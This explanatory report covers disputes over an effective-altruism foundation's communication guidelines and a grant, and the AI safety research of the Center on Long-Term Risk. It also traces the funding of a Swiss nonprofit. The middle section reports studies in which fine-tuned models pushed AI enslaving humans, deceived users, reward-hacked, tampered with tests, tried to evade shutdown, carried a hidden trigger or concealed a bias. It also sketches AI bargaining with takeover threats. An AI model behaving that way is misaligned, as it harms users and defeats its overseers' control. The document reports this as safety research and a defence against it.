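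Both documents are now public, so anyone can check a good part of Knutsson's case. At first neither was public, and both asked readers to get permission before sharing them. The Foundation's version covered scholarly publications as well as blogs and social media. It suggested citing Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman, all of whom had written or endorsed the other document. One passage warned that content might be risky if it made "the option of destroying the world" salient, and linked to Knutsson's paper *The World Destruction Argument*. Beckstead had written one set of guidelines, contributed examples to the other and investigated the grant.

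The best evidence that the guidelines and the grant were connected comes from the Foundation's plans for 2020. The Foundation wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

Knutsson also quoted messages from Torges. On July 18 Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and said that the Foundation would do less to promote pessimism about the future and concern about s-risks, and that in return more widely read texts would take its perspective into account. The Foundation had already commented on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to its workshop in May. A week later, Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson didn't feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic. Knutsson took this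 to mean that Beckstead wanted to know who had endorsed them.

Other claims depend on Knutsson's account of private conversations and messages:

- A manager at the Foundation gave him the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines.
- He understood from Torges that the guidelines were binding on people whom the Foundation employed or funded.
- Someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.
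- Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges let the matter drop.
- Vollmer told him that he might have discouraged someone from writing a forum post about the paper if the post had used the phrase "world destruction".
- Torges contacted a philosophy professor who had given notice of a seminar arguing that it isn't unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson didn't know what Torges said, and wouldn't have minded a simple warning about extremists.

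These claims are specific, and several fit what the guidelines recommend. A staff member who believed in the guidelines would naturally suggest a less alarming title. That would be ordinary advice from a friend, and Knutsson noted that it hadn't bothered him when someone else proposed a change after acceptance. He objected to this suggestion because it came from an organization that had just received a large grant, and because one of the grant's investigators had defended the views his paper challenged.

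### What he inferred

Knutsson also thought Beckstead would have liked the paper to remain unpublished, or at least to change in certain ways, and doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord had all promoted consequentialist ideas with violent implications of their own. Classical utilitarianism seems to imply that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with happier beings, if this had no bad side effects. Knutsson argued that people who feared philosophy might inspire killers should have worried about this as well.

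Beckstead's document partly answers the objection. He warned that naive consequentialism can lead to harm, and he asked mainstream authors to counter it by citing work on moral uncertainty and on the risks of acting alone. But he didn't ask them to stop arguing that the future could be enormously valuable, while the Foundation discouraged its side from arguing the opposite. Knutsson was right that the two sides treated dangerous ideas differently. We can infer little about anyone's motives from this, because a person can sincerely fear violence and also be pleased when a rival moral view gets less attention.

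He didn't accuse anyone at the Foundation of malice, called Torges a nice guy and admitted that he couldn't prove everything he suspected. He no longer had access to the July version, and the Foundation wouldn't send it to him, but he thought it might have used stronger language than the September one.

### The unanswered questions

Knutsson emailed Open Philanthropy to ask whether it had explicitly or implicitly made the guidelines a condition of the grant, and whether Beckstead had influenced what the Foundation wrote. According to the account on his website (Knutsson, 2019), a communications officer answered twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page.

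According to a separate account by Knutsson (2019), he also asked Torges at the Foundation whether anyone outside it had expressed opinions about which texts to recommend, and whether Beckstead had wanted a reference to his own thesis. Torges first replied that he couldn't share further information, and then that the Foundation wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had seen no reply by the end of the month.

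Both organizations publicly described themselves as committed to openness, and they could have said in one sentence whether there was a condition. Their refusal looks bad, but it doesn't prove they had something to hide. Knutsson had already publicly accused them of troubling behavior, and people accused in public often decide to say as little as possible.

The grant may never have had a formal condition. Open Philanthropy had doubts about how the Foundation communicated and wanted to encourage a change. The Foundation began writing its guidelines about four months before the award, knew that better relations could bring in large donors, and was working on the guidelines with an Open Philanthropy employee. An applicant in that position can work out what would help without being told. A scholar worried about the influence of money on philosophy would find an unspoken expectation almost as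 troubling as a written condition, and much harder to detect.

### The Foundation's response

The Foundation published both sets of guidelines in December 2019, about two months after Knutsson's essay, and said that some community members had asked for transparency and that it agreed with them. It also confirmed it had worked with Beckstead on the project, which answered one of Knutsson's questions in general terms. It didn't discuss whether the grant had depended on the result.

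In the same report, the Foundation listed its handling of the guidelines among the year's mistakes. It now thought it should have sought feedback more systematically, and some people in its network were dissatisfied with the outcome. It had intended to describe the project in its year-end update, but now believed it should have published the full text sooner.

Vollmer gave a more favorable account when readers commented on the announcement, saying that the Foundation had asked community members for their views and that most were in favor. Both accounts could be accurate if the Foundation consulted people informally, heard mostly praise and missed the people most likely to object. Knutsson was an obvious person to consult early, because the guidelines linked to his paper. By his account, he first saw the guidelines in July, when Beckstead's document already had its list of endorsers.

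### Was it lopsided?

One of those readers raised a different objection, which would apply even if everyone had behaved impeccably. Mainstream longtermists gave up very little by mentioning flawed futures and s-risks, which are terrible by their standards too, but suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against their own moral views and tone down their arguments against other people's. The reader asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned any specific suffering-focused views, such as negative utilitarianism or the Asymmetry.

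Vollmer replied that the two documents were fairly similar. Both asked authors to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered most to the other group, while representing their own views honestly. He also thought balanced writing would make suffering-focused ethics more persuasive to effective altruists, though he was less sure about other audiences. The Foundation's recent workshops and requests for comments on drafts had received far more engagement than its earlier writing on ethics.

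He was right that Beckstead asked for some moral concessions. Authors who have to state that their conclusion depends on the value of creating happy people admit that a reasonable reader might disagree. But Beckstead did not ask them to present the best arguments for disagreeing. He recommended readings, mostly about s-risks and priorities, so that authors could inform themselves. The Foundation, by contrast, wanted its authors to include opposing arguments in the text and suggested works to cite.

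The guidelines also differed in what they asked each side to give up, and the objection is correct about this. Beckstead mostly asked mainstream authors to add things, such as an acknowledgment, an assumption or an idea for reducing harm. The Foundation also asked its authors to omit the claim that the future may be bad overall, which some of them considered true and important. Beckstead didn't ask his side to omit the claim that the future will be good.

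This doesn't necessarily make the exchange unfair, since concessions in a moral trade are supposed to be small for the side that makes them. If mainstream authors could help reduce s-risks by adding a few paragraphs with very little effort, suffering-focused people should welcome the bargain, unless those paragraphs would have appeared anyway. Mainstream longtermists had long had reasons to discuss s-risks, but the two groups had hardly collaborated before 2018, so the guidelines may have led to some discussion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The most concrete signs that they did are the Foundation's comments on Ord's book and on 80,000 Hours' material, although Torges mentioned these without explaining what had changed in the texts.

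The Foundation may not have given up much either, since it was already moving from advocacy to research. It told authors that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. If so, few of them were eager to publish the opposite view. The exchange therefore looks good for the Foundation, which gained money, contacts and attention.

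Someone who thought spreading suffering-focused ethics was the most important task would judge the exchange differently. She might consider more attention to s-risks poor compensation, especially if she thought future generations' values would matter more than any particular piece of AI research. The reader who raised the objection made a similar point, but after seeing Beckstead's text came to think the exchange might be fair anyway.

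People outside the Foundation had the strongest complaint. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak for the whole suffering-focused community, but they also told its members that their behavior would affect how far others reciprocated. This put some pressure on authors who had no part in the agreement. A university philosopher, for example, received none of the grant and had no say in the terms, yet she risked looking uncooperative unless she followed the guidelines, which would make her writing part of what the Foundation could offer. Mainstream authors outside the endorsing organizations were in a similar position but had less to lose, because Beckstead asked less of them.

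### The promised reassessment

The Foundation planned to reassess the costs and benefits at the end of 2020. Vollmer said it would then adjust the guidelines or, in the worst case, drop them. He left in June 2020. At the end of that year, the Foundation, by then called the Center on Long-Term Risk, reported in *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that it had postponed the evaluation by a few months.

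According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), staff considered the guidelines in 2021, talked to Open Philanthropy and decided to extend their commitment until at least the end of 2022. They acknowledged that they had spent less time on this than they wanted, and planned a more thorough evaluation for 2022. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) doesn't mention the guidelines. By then the Center had a funding shortfall and had cut its budget for the next year by 30%, which may be part of the reason.

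The Center therefore renewed the arrangement without publishing any account of its drawbacks or achievements. Staff wrote of a "commitment" and consulted Open Philanthropy before extending it, which makes the guidelines sound more like an agreement between two parties than one organization's advice on style. The extension also outlasted the two-year grant, which is weak evidence that the Center believed in the guidelines for their own sake, though it may also have hoped for more money.

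The Center could at least have evaluated the benefits by listing the mainstream texts that changed after its comments and the outside researchers who started work on s-risks because of the new contacts. The drawbacks are harder to identify because authors rarely announce that they decided not to write a paper. The Center would have had to ask them privately, including those who, like Knutsson, had left on bad terms.

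### An organization that kept arguing for the ethics

While the Center on Long-Term Risk was putting less emphasis on moral advocacy, two other researchers founded an organization that openly engaged in it. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding started the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. Vinding published *Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications* that May. In its first fundraiser, the Center for Reducing Suffering promised donors that it would be "fully transparent about our values and our strategy".

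In its *Strategic Plan*, the new Center for Reducing Suffering argues that any attempt to do good should start with clarity about one's goals. Its own primary goal is to reduce suffering, with a focus on those who are worst off. It treats the suffering of wild animals, and possibly of invertebrates and artificial beings, as equally important. Its research covers suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and which practical priorities would reduce suffering most. It commits to cooperating with people who have other priorities, but considers the suffering-focused perspective important in its own right and often neglected.

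The Center for Reducing Suffering is also openly unsure whether, when or in what form powerful AI will arrive, and tries not to concentrate on any one scenario, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk spends most of its effort on AI. Baumann and Vinding want to start a research program that people in many academic fields can join, and to persuade more people to care about the worst suffering.

In December 2019, the reader who had called the exchange lopsided suggested a division of labor, with one center doing research that anyone could support and the other making the moral case, and mentioned talk of a second organization. The two centers could look like the result of such a plan, but the founders don't describe them that way. When they explained in 2020 what gap they were filling, they pointed to open-ended research on how best to reduce suffering. In a public question session, Baumann recommended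 that donors interested in s-risks support both centers. He described both as doing crucial research on reducing s-risks, without assigning ethics to one and AI to the other.

The two organizations were also close in practice. Baumann sat on the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021 and 2022 and helped manage its grant fund. He had also written an influential article on malevolent leaders with David Althaus, who wrote the Foundation's guidelines with three others. The work did become more specialized, but the available statements suggest that this was because the founders had different interests, not because anyone had agreed on it.

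Fearing that pessimistic ideas could inspire violence, the Foundation had hoped to keep readers safe by saying less about the bleakest questions. Baumann and Vinding's organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering, would rather discuss the ethics at length and explain why violence is a mistake. Baumann calls it a common misconception that suffering-focused views have dangerous implications, for example about destroying the world. When the Center announced a six-week course on suffering-focused ethics for the summer of 2026, it argued that neglect allows such misconceptions to fester. No one seems to have compared the two approaches, and violence of this kind is so rare that a comparison would be difficult.

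Its tone is still close to what the Foundation recommended. The course covers moral uncertainty and arguments against suffering-focused ethics, and spends a week on common objections. On its website, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that cooperation is especially important for preventing the worst outcomes, because escalating conflict could cause them and almost everyone wants to avoid them. An organization can evidently follow much of the advice on balance and compromise while ignoring the advice to avoid the subject.

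The Center for Reducing Suffering later published Knutsson's writing on population ethics and the introduction to suffering-focused ethics that he wrote with Vinding.

The organization has remained small. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025), it sought $200,000 to maintain and strengthen its team in 2026, half of what the Center on Long-Term Risk was seeking at about the same time, and reported that all its money came from individual donors. Baumann had told prospective donors years earlier that there was less money for reducing s-risks because Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in effective altruism, didn't focus on them. Arguing openly for suffering-focused ethics may make it harder to get institutional funding. But the Center for Reducing Suffering is also younger than the Center on Long-Term Risk and does little of the technical AI research that large longtermist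 funders like to support, so its ethics may not be the main obstacle.

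## What has the Center on Long-Term Risk's research given to the wider AI safety field?

The Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it malicious in general, and it led work on a simple way to prevent this. Many other safety researchers have taken up both results, usually for reasons unconnected with s-risks. The Center's theory of how AI systems could bargain without catastrophic conflict is closer to its original concerns, but so far only a few researchers have developed it.

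### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues fine-tuned several language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws for a user and didn't mention the flaws. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, the resulting models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in response to questions unrelated to coding. This effect, which the researchers named emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

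A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, though every fine-tuned model also gave aligned answers some of the time.

The control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models didn't become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The insecure-code models also behaved differently from jailbroken models, which simply accept harmful requests. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model was misaligned only when the prompt contained the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed it.

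Niels Warncke was the Center's author on the original paper. Daniel Tan, another author, joined the Center's staff later that year after its summer fellowship. Betley works at Truthful AI, a separate research group, and the Center describes its part as a collaboration.

Two follow-up studies by people connected to the Center showed that the training data can look much more innocent. Mia Taylor, who led the Center's research for part of 2025, worked with Betley, Evans and others on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it as intended. They collected over a thousand examples of reward hacking on short, harmless tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Coding systems have learned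 to tamper with their tests in real training runs, so a company might produce this kind of misalignment by accident. The researchers called their evidence preliminary because their tasks and training method were simpler than those in real training runs.

The other study trained GPT-4.1 on examples that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but contained no misbehavior. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original paper. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

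Other researchers have since widely reproduced emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The effect varies between test questions, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers.

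These percentages are only roughly comparable. Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same outputs. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

The cause is still in dispute. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, and narrow training makes a nasty one more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers identified a set of directions in the model's internal activity, and removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it misaligned. The directions overlapped with those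 associated with the normal assistant, so the intervention might merely have disrupted the model's usual behavior. However, misalignment stayed at zero when the researchers repeated the experiment without the overlap.

### Inoculation prompting

The Center played a larger part in finding a remedy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did the work at the Center with grants from Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their method has four steps:

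1. Write a short instruction that asks for the trait you don't want the model to acquire.
2. Add this instruction to the start of the training examples.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In a simple test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn to do both. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

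Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for a bad trait during training can prevent it because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Standard training penalizes a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct training text. Suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, for a penalty of about 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.1, and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to write in them.

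For emergent misalignment, the researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It almost completely prevented models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes from becoming broadly misaligned, though the inoculated models still gave a misaligned answer very occasionally. They also kept the narrow habits they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. The method therefore limits how far bad behavior spreads, but developers would need something else to remove the original fault.

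The wording matters, since an instruction describing subtle errors in code worked but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors failed. The explanation also fits the security-class result in the original study, because insecure code is unsurprising when the user has asked for it.

A group in Anthropic's fellowship program found the same method independently. Their paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), starts from the common problem that companies often train models on imperfect data and better supervision is expensive. In one of the paper's four settings, the training data contained programs that cheated by producing only the answers the tests expected. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the model learned to program but was much less likely to cheat once the instruction was removed. In another setting, a model learned to solve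 math problems without learning to agree with users' wrong guesses.

Wichers and colleagues also offer a quick way to choose an instruction. Developers can try several on the original model and pick the one that produces the most bad behavior, since such instructions generally work best. But the correlation is noisy, and developers have to know in advance which behavior they want to prevent. In some cases the method made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and longer training could weaken its benefits.

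Both papers studied fine-tuning on fixed examples. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, and reward hacking arises naturally there. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, concurrent and later work by Anthropic found that inoculation prompting could prevent reward hacking and the resulting emergent misalignment. This is the clearest case of a leading AI company building on the Center's line of research, although regular use in the company's products would be stronger evidence of influence than an experiment.

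### Problems with the remedy

Much of the later criticism has come from the Center itself. The Center's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeated and extended seven earlier experiments. It found that an arbitrary fixed instruction can also stop a trait from appearing later, because the model learns to show the trait only when it sees that instruction. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the change of prompt between training and testing. Varying the instruction's wording helped models keep the desired trait but also brought back more of the undesired one.

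The bad behavior can also return. Tan and colleagues had already found that an ordinary instruction about writing code could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that a prompt is more likely to do this if it produces internal activity similar to the inoculation instruction's, even if the words differ. Blocking similarly worded prompts therefore wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

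In *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace these problems to the use of one instruction for every example, which never shows the model how to behave without it. They instead give varied, ordinary prompts to examples that are almost certainly safe. When safe examples made up 5% of the data, repeating them until they filled a quarter of the training reduced leakage to the level of a model trained only on clean data. Developers should inoculate any example they are unsure about, because inoculating a safe example does little harm, while leaving a bad example uninoculated makes the bad trait part of the model's normal behavior again.

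Another approach replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that gives the model the bad trait during training. Developers remove the adapter afterwards. This can help when no instruction reliably produces the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit emergent misalignment from the original model, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Across nine experiments, adapters offered better trade-offs between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the results were too uncertain to show how much better.

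### Why malice matters more to some people

The Center studies emergent misalignment as part of its work on personas. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argue that training a model to show one trait of a persona can bring out the persona's other traits. They want to use this to influence how models behave in untested situations.

Malice in AI systems is especially relevant to s-risks because a sadistic or spiteful system might keep people alive to suffer, while an indifferent one might kill them to get resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* warns that powerful systems with malicious traits could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. The Center is primarily concerned with suffering that someone creates deliberately. Its earlier experimental work looked mainly at suffering caused by conflict,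 but it now also studies systems that might deliberately cause suffering for other reasons.

The invented scores from the worked example show why the two groups of longtermists differ in emphasis. Suppose a future under a malicious AI is as bad as one of large-scale conflict, scoring −50 on the mainstream view and −100 on the suffering-focused view, while an indifferent AI causes extinction, which scores 0. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a malicious AI to an indifferent one gains 0.5 on the mainstream view and 1 on the suffering-focused view. Shifting a point from an indifferent AI to a flourishing future gains 1 on the mainstream view and loses 0.01 on the suffering-focused view. A technique that turns a would-be malicious system into a helpful one combines the two shifts, which is a net gain on both views, so both groups want it.

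Safety researchers don't need any view about astronomical suffering to care about this work. A company needs to know whether a small flaw in its training data could produce a coding assistant that advises poisoning a spouse. Other papers from the Center have the same broad appeal. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues asked language models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, which made the model, than when the company was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose that the choice of company had influenced its answer.

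*A Case for Model Persona Research* also lists ways the approach could fail. Heavy optimization might produce the same tendencies whatever persona a model starts with, and human psychology might not help us understand the characters of superintelligent systems. The authors are betting that the first powerful systems will meaningfully resemble today's. They say they don't know what else they could study now that would be much more likely to apply to future systems.

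### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center's other main agenda is based on the assumption that AI systems may threaten each other even if nobody is malicious. It focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in bargaining that leave no party worse off. The idea began at the Center. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post in 2017.

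Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, developed a more general mathematical version. In their opening example, two invented countries discover oil in the desert between them. Both want to annex the desert, but they fear a war if both insist. Each can send a skilled representative with instructions to do their best. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the countries could coordinate on different instructions, for example by ruling out some options, so that both would be sure to do at least as well as under the original instructions.

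Suppose, using invented numbers, that two agents have an 80% chance of reaching an agreement, in which case each gains 5, and a 20% chance of fighting, in which case each loses 10. On average each gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. They then agree to replace the fight with a mild substitute in which each loses only 1, such as a simulated war whose result they promise to honor. If they bargain exactly as before, the average rises to 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. They don't need to know how likely a fight was, because the substitute raises each agent's average by 9*p*, where *p* is that probability.

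The agents also don't need to agree on a fair division of what they are bargaining over. This is useful because two agents who each expect to get their way may never agree on one.

But if fights do less damage, the agents may demand more. With the substitute in place, each agent averages 5 − 6*p*, which is less than the original 2 if bargaining fails more than half the time. One agent could also lose while the other gains. If the first agent becomes more aggressive and agreements give it 8 and the second agent 2, the second agent averages only 1.4 even if they still reach agreement 80% of the time, less than the 2 it would have averaged by refusing the arrangement.

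The improvement therefore works only if the substitute is no worse for either party than the real fight, both can commit to accepting its result, and neither uses it as an excuse to bargain harder. Each also needs good enough evidence of the other's commitments to rely on them.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how to preserve the original incentives in a version of Chicken. If both drivers dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives her 0 and the first driver 8. She would never normally do this, because swerving always gives her more.

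Instead of driving, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, having committed themselves to what will follow:

| What they write | What they then do | Old payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | Hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of crashing and a 7/12 chance of both swerving | −9, −9 | −2, −2 on average |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | The first dares, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
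| Both write "swerve" | The first swerves, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the remaining case, only the second driver writes "dare", and the payoffs are 3 and 5. Each new payoff is 2.5 plus half the old one, so the game has the same structure but the differences between payoffs are halved. No payoff falls, and almost all of them rise. The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse for them and play games with the same structure in the same way.

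### Why agents might not use them

Because safe Pareto improvements would benefit everyone, advanced AI systems may use them without outside help. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers this probable but not overwhelmingly likely.

Agents may fear that others will demand more. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, since different substitutes can favor different parties, and this would recreate the bargaining problem they were trying to solve. In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the Center's researchers identified conditions under which each agent would still want to take part. Their solution lets agents renegotiate after bargaining fails and guarantees that neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

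In DiGiovanni's example, two systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they keep the same incompatible demands, but when talks fail, both attempt a takeover without the device. This outcome is still terrible, but both prefer it to doomsday.

The result depends on three assumptions that the Center wants to relax. It assumes that the agents choose their commitments independently, that each can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects agents who reject the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the first assumption may be unnecessary.

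It is also unclear what "bargaining as before" means. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side accepts a safe Pareto improvement, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the beginning that the other side would refuse. Just expecting the arrangement to be available has then made the agent more aggressive. Researchers disagree about whether a good arrangement must rule this out.

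Early decisions could prevent agents from using even a good arrangement. Two systems might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of the same resource before either learns what the other has done. Developers could also cause problems by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if that would prevent something worse.

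### What the Center wants from AI companies

The Center plans to ask companies to keep safe Pareto improvements available when doing so takes few resources. DiGiovanni wants to persuade the technical staff who decide on training, deployment and commitments, many of whom won't know the relevant game theory. He isn't asking for resource-intensive or far-reaching changes at this stage.

The Center might ask AI developers to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data. It might also ask them to add an exception to rules against changing an AI system's values, so that the system could adopt a surrogate goal if it was impossible to consult any humans. The Center may also produce a checklist of decisions that could rule out these improvements. Developers would probably be most reluctant to accept the exception. DiGiovanni thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment,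 but a safety team may not want its system deciding for itself when humans are unreachable.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is also testing whether current models recommend commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about them. It has published a short report on its first tests. It hopes to share examples with companies' safety teams and show that simple measures, such as giving a model better background material, can help. These plans reflect advice from outside researchers at a February 2026 workshop, who, according to the Center, stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test for unambiguously bad behavior.

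DiGiovanni wants to proceed carefully because changing how models bargain could have large, harmful side effects. This is one reason the Center looks for narrow and obvious errors instead of trying to train a general bargaining style.

### How far the work has spread

The research on emergent misalignment has had the greatest influence. It was published in *Nature*, and the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have followed up on it. The independent studies from 2026 confirm that interest extends well beyond the Center's own network. The Center's share of the credit is harder to determine, because one of the eight original authors came from the Center and another group led the project.

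The Center contributed more to inoculation prompting, which its researchers named and showed could prevent emergent misalignment. Their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, was accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. But a paper on the same method from Anthropic's fellowship program came out on the same day, according to *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing both. The field would therefore have had the basic method without the Center, though perhaps not its application to malicious personas, or not as soon.

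Safe Pareto improvements have attracted steady but limited academic work. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do, including promises not to use certain actions. In randomly generated games, the paper's newer methods, such as payments between players, produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did. Results from such games don't establish whether real AI systems would trust each other enough to use these arrangements. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* series opened with a seminar by Sauerberg on the subject. He and Oesterheld work at American universities, but Oesterheld used to work at the Center, and Sauerberg is mentoring one of its 2026 summer fellows.

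Other work has had little chance to influence anyone because the Center hasn't released it. This includes much of its research on when interventions might backfire and, as of its 2025 review, a project on spite that the Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund. The project examined whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings. Spite bears more directly on s-risks than insecure code does, so the Center's most widely used results aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for its mission.

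Adoption by other researchers is good evidence that the work is useful for AI safety, but very weak evidence that s-risks have fallen. For inoculation prompting to prevent an astronomical catastrophe, a developer would have to use it on a system that would otherwise have become powerful and malicious, and the benefits would have to last through all later training. The experiments so far mostly measure how models without such power answer short questions.

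An inoculated model may still behave maliciously when someone gives it the original instruction, which is a serious problem if the worst outcomes come from cruel people who want a cruel AI. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried pairing the instruction with some safe answers, which made it a less effective trigger. They also tried tying the bad behavior to a password that a company could block, but this helps only while the company controls access to the model.

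## Where does the money of the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, come from, and what does it fund?

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, got most of its early wealth from digital tokens issued by the FTX crypto exchange, and later invested in the AI company Anthropic. It funds work on conflict between AI systems, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems and animals. It allocated $30 million to grants and investments in 2025 and can now allocate up to $100 million a year.

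### Names and people

The nonprofit is an association based in Basel. It started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. By 2025 it had renamed itself Macroscopic Ventures.

*Transparency* (Center for Emerging Risk Research, 2021) lists four board members: Ruairí Donnelly (president), David Althaus (vice president), Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. Vollmer had run the Effective Altruism Foundation with Stefan Torges until June 2020, and Althaus had helped write its communication guidelines. Torges gave the earliest public figure for the new nonprofit's wealth in the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2020. The nonprofit and the Center on Long-Term Risk were legally separate, but they had people in common, and the Center became one of the nonprofit's grantees.

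### Tokens from FTX

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how part of his pay became the charity's fortune. FTX let early employees buy its new token, FTT, for 5 cents, weeks before public trading began at $1. Donnelly asked to exchange $562,000 of his salary for about 11.2 million tokens. At his request, FTX sent them as a grant to the Swiss charity he had co-founded. At the first public price, they were worth about $11.2 million, about twenty times the salary he had given up.

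The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX. According to CryptoPotato, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that most of the charity's wealth came from his transfer. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that the charity gained $150 million, but also that it sold the tokens for $1 each. These figures conflict, because the charity would have had to sell its 11.2 million tokens at an average of about $13 each to make $150 million.

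Its reported wealth rose and fell sharply. The figures below come from the EA Forum wiki, which gives equity (assets minus debts) for the first three dates and assets for the last.

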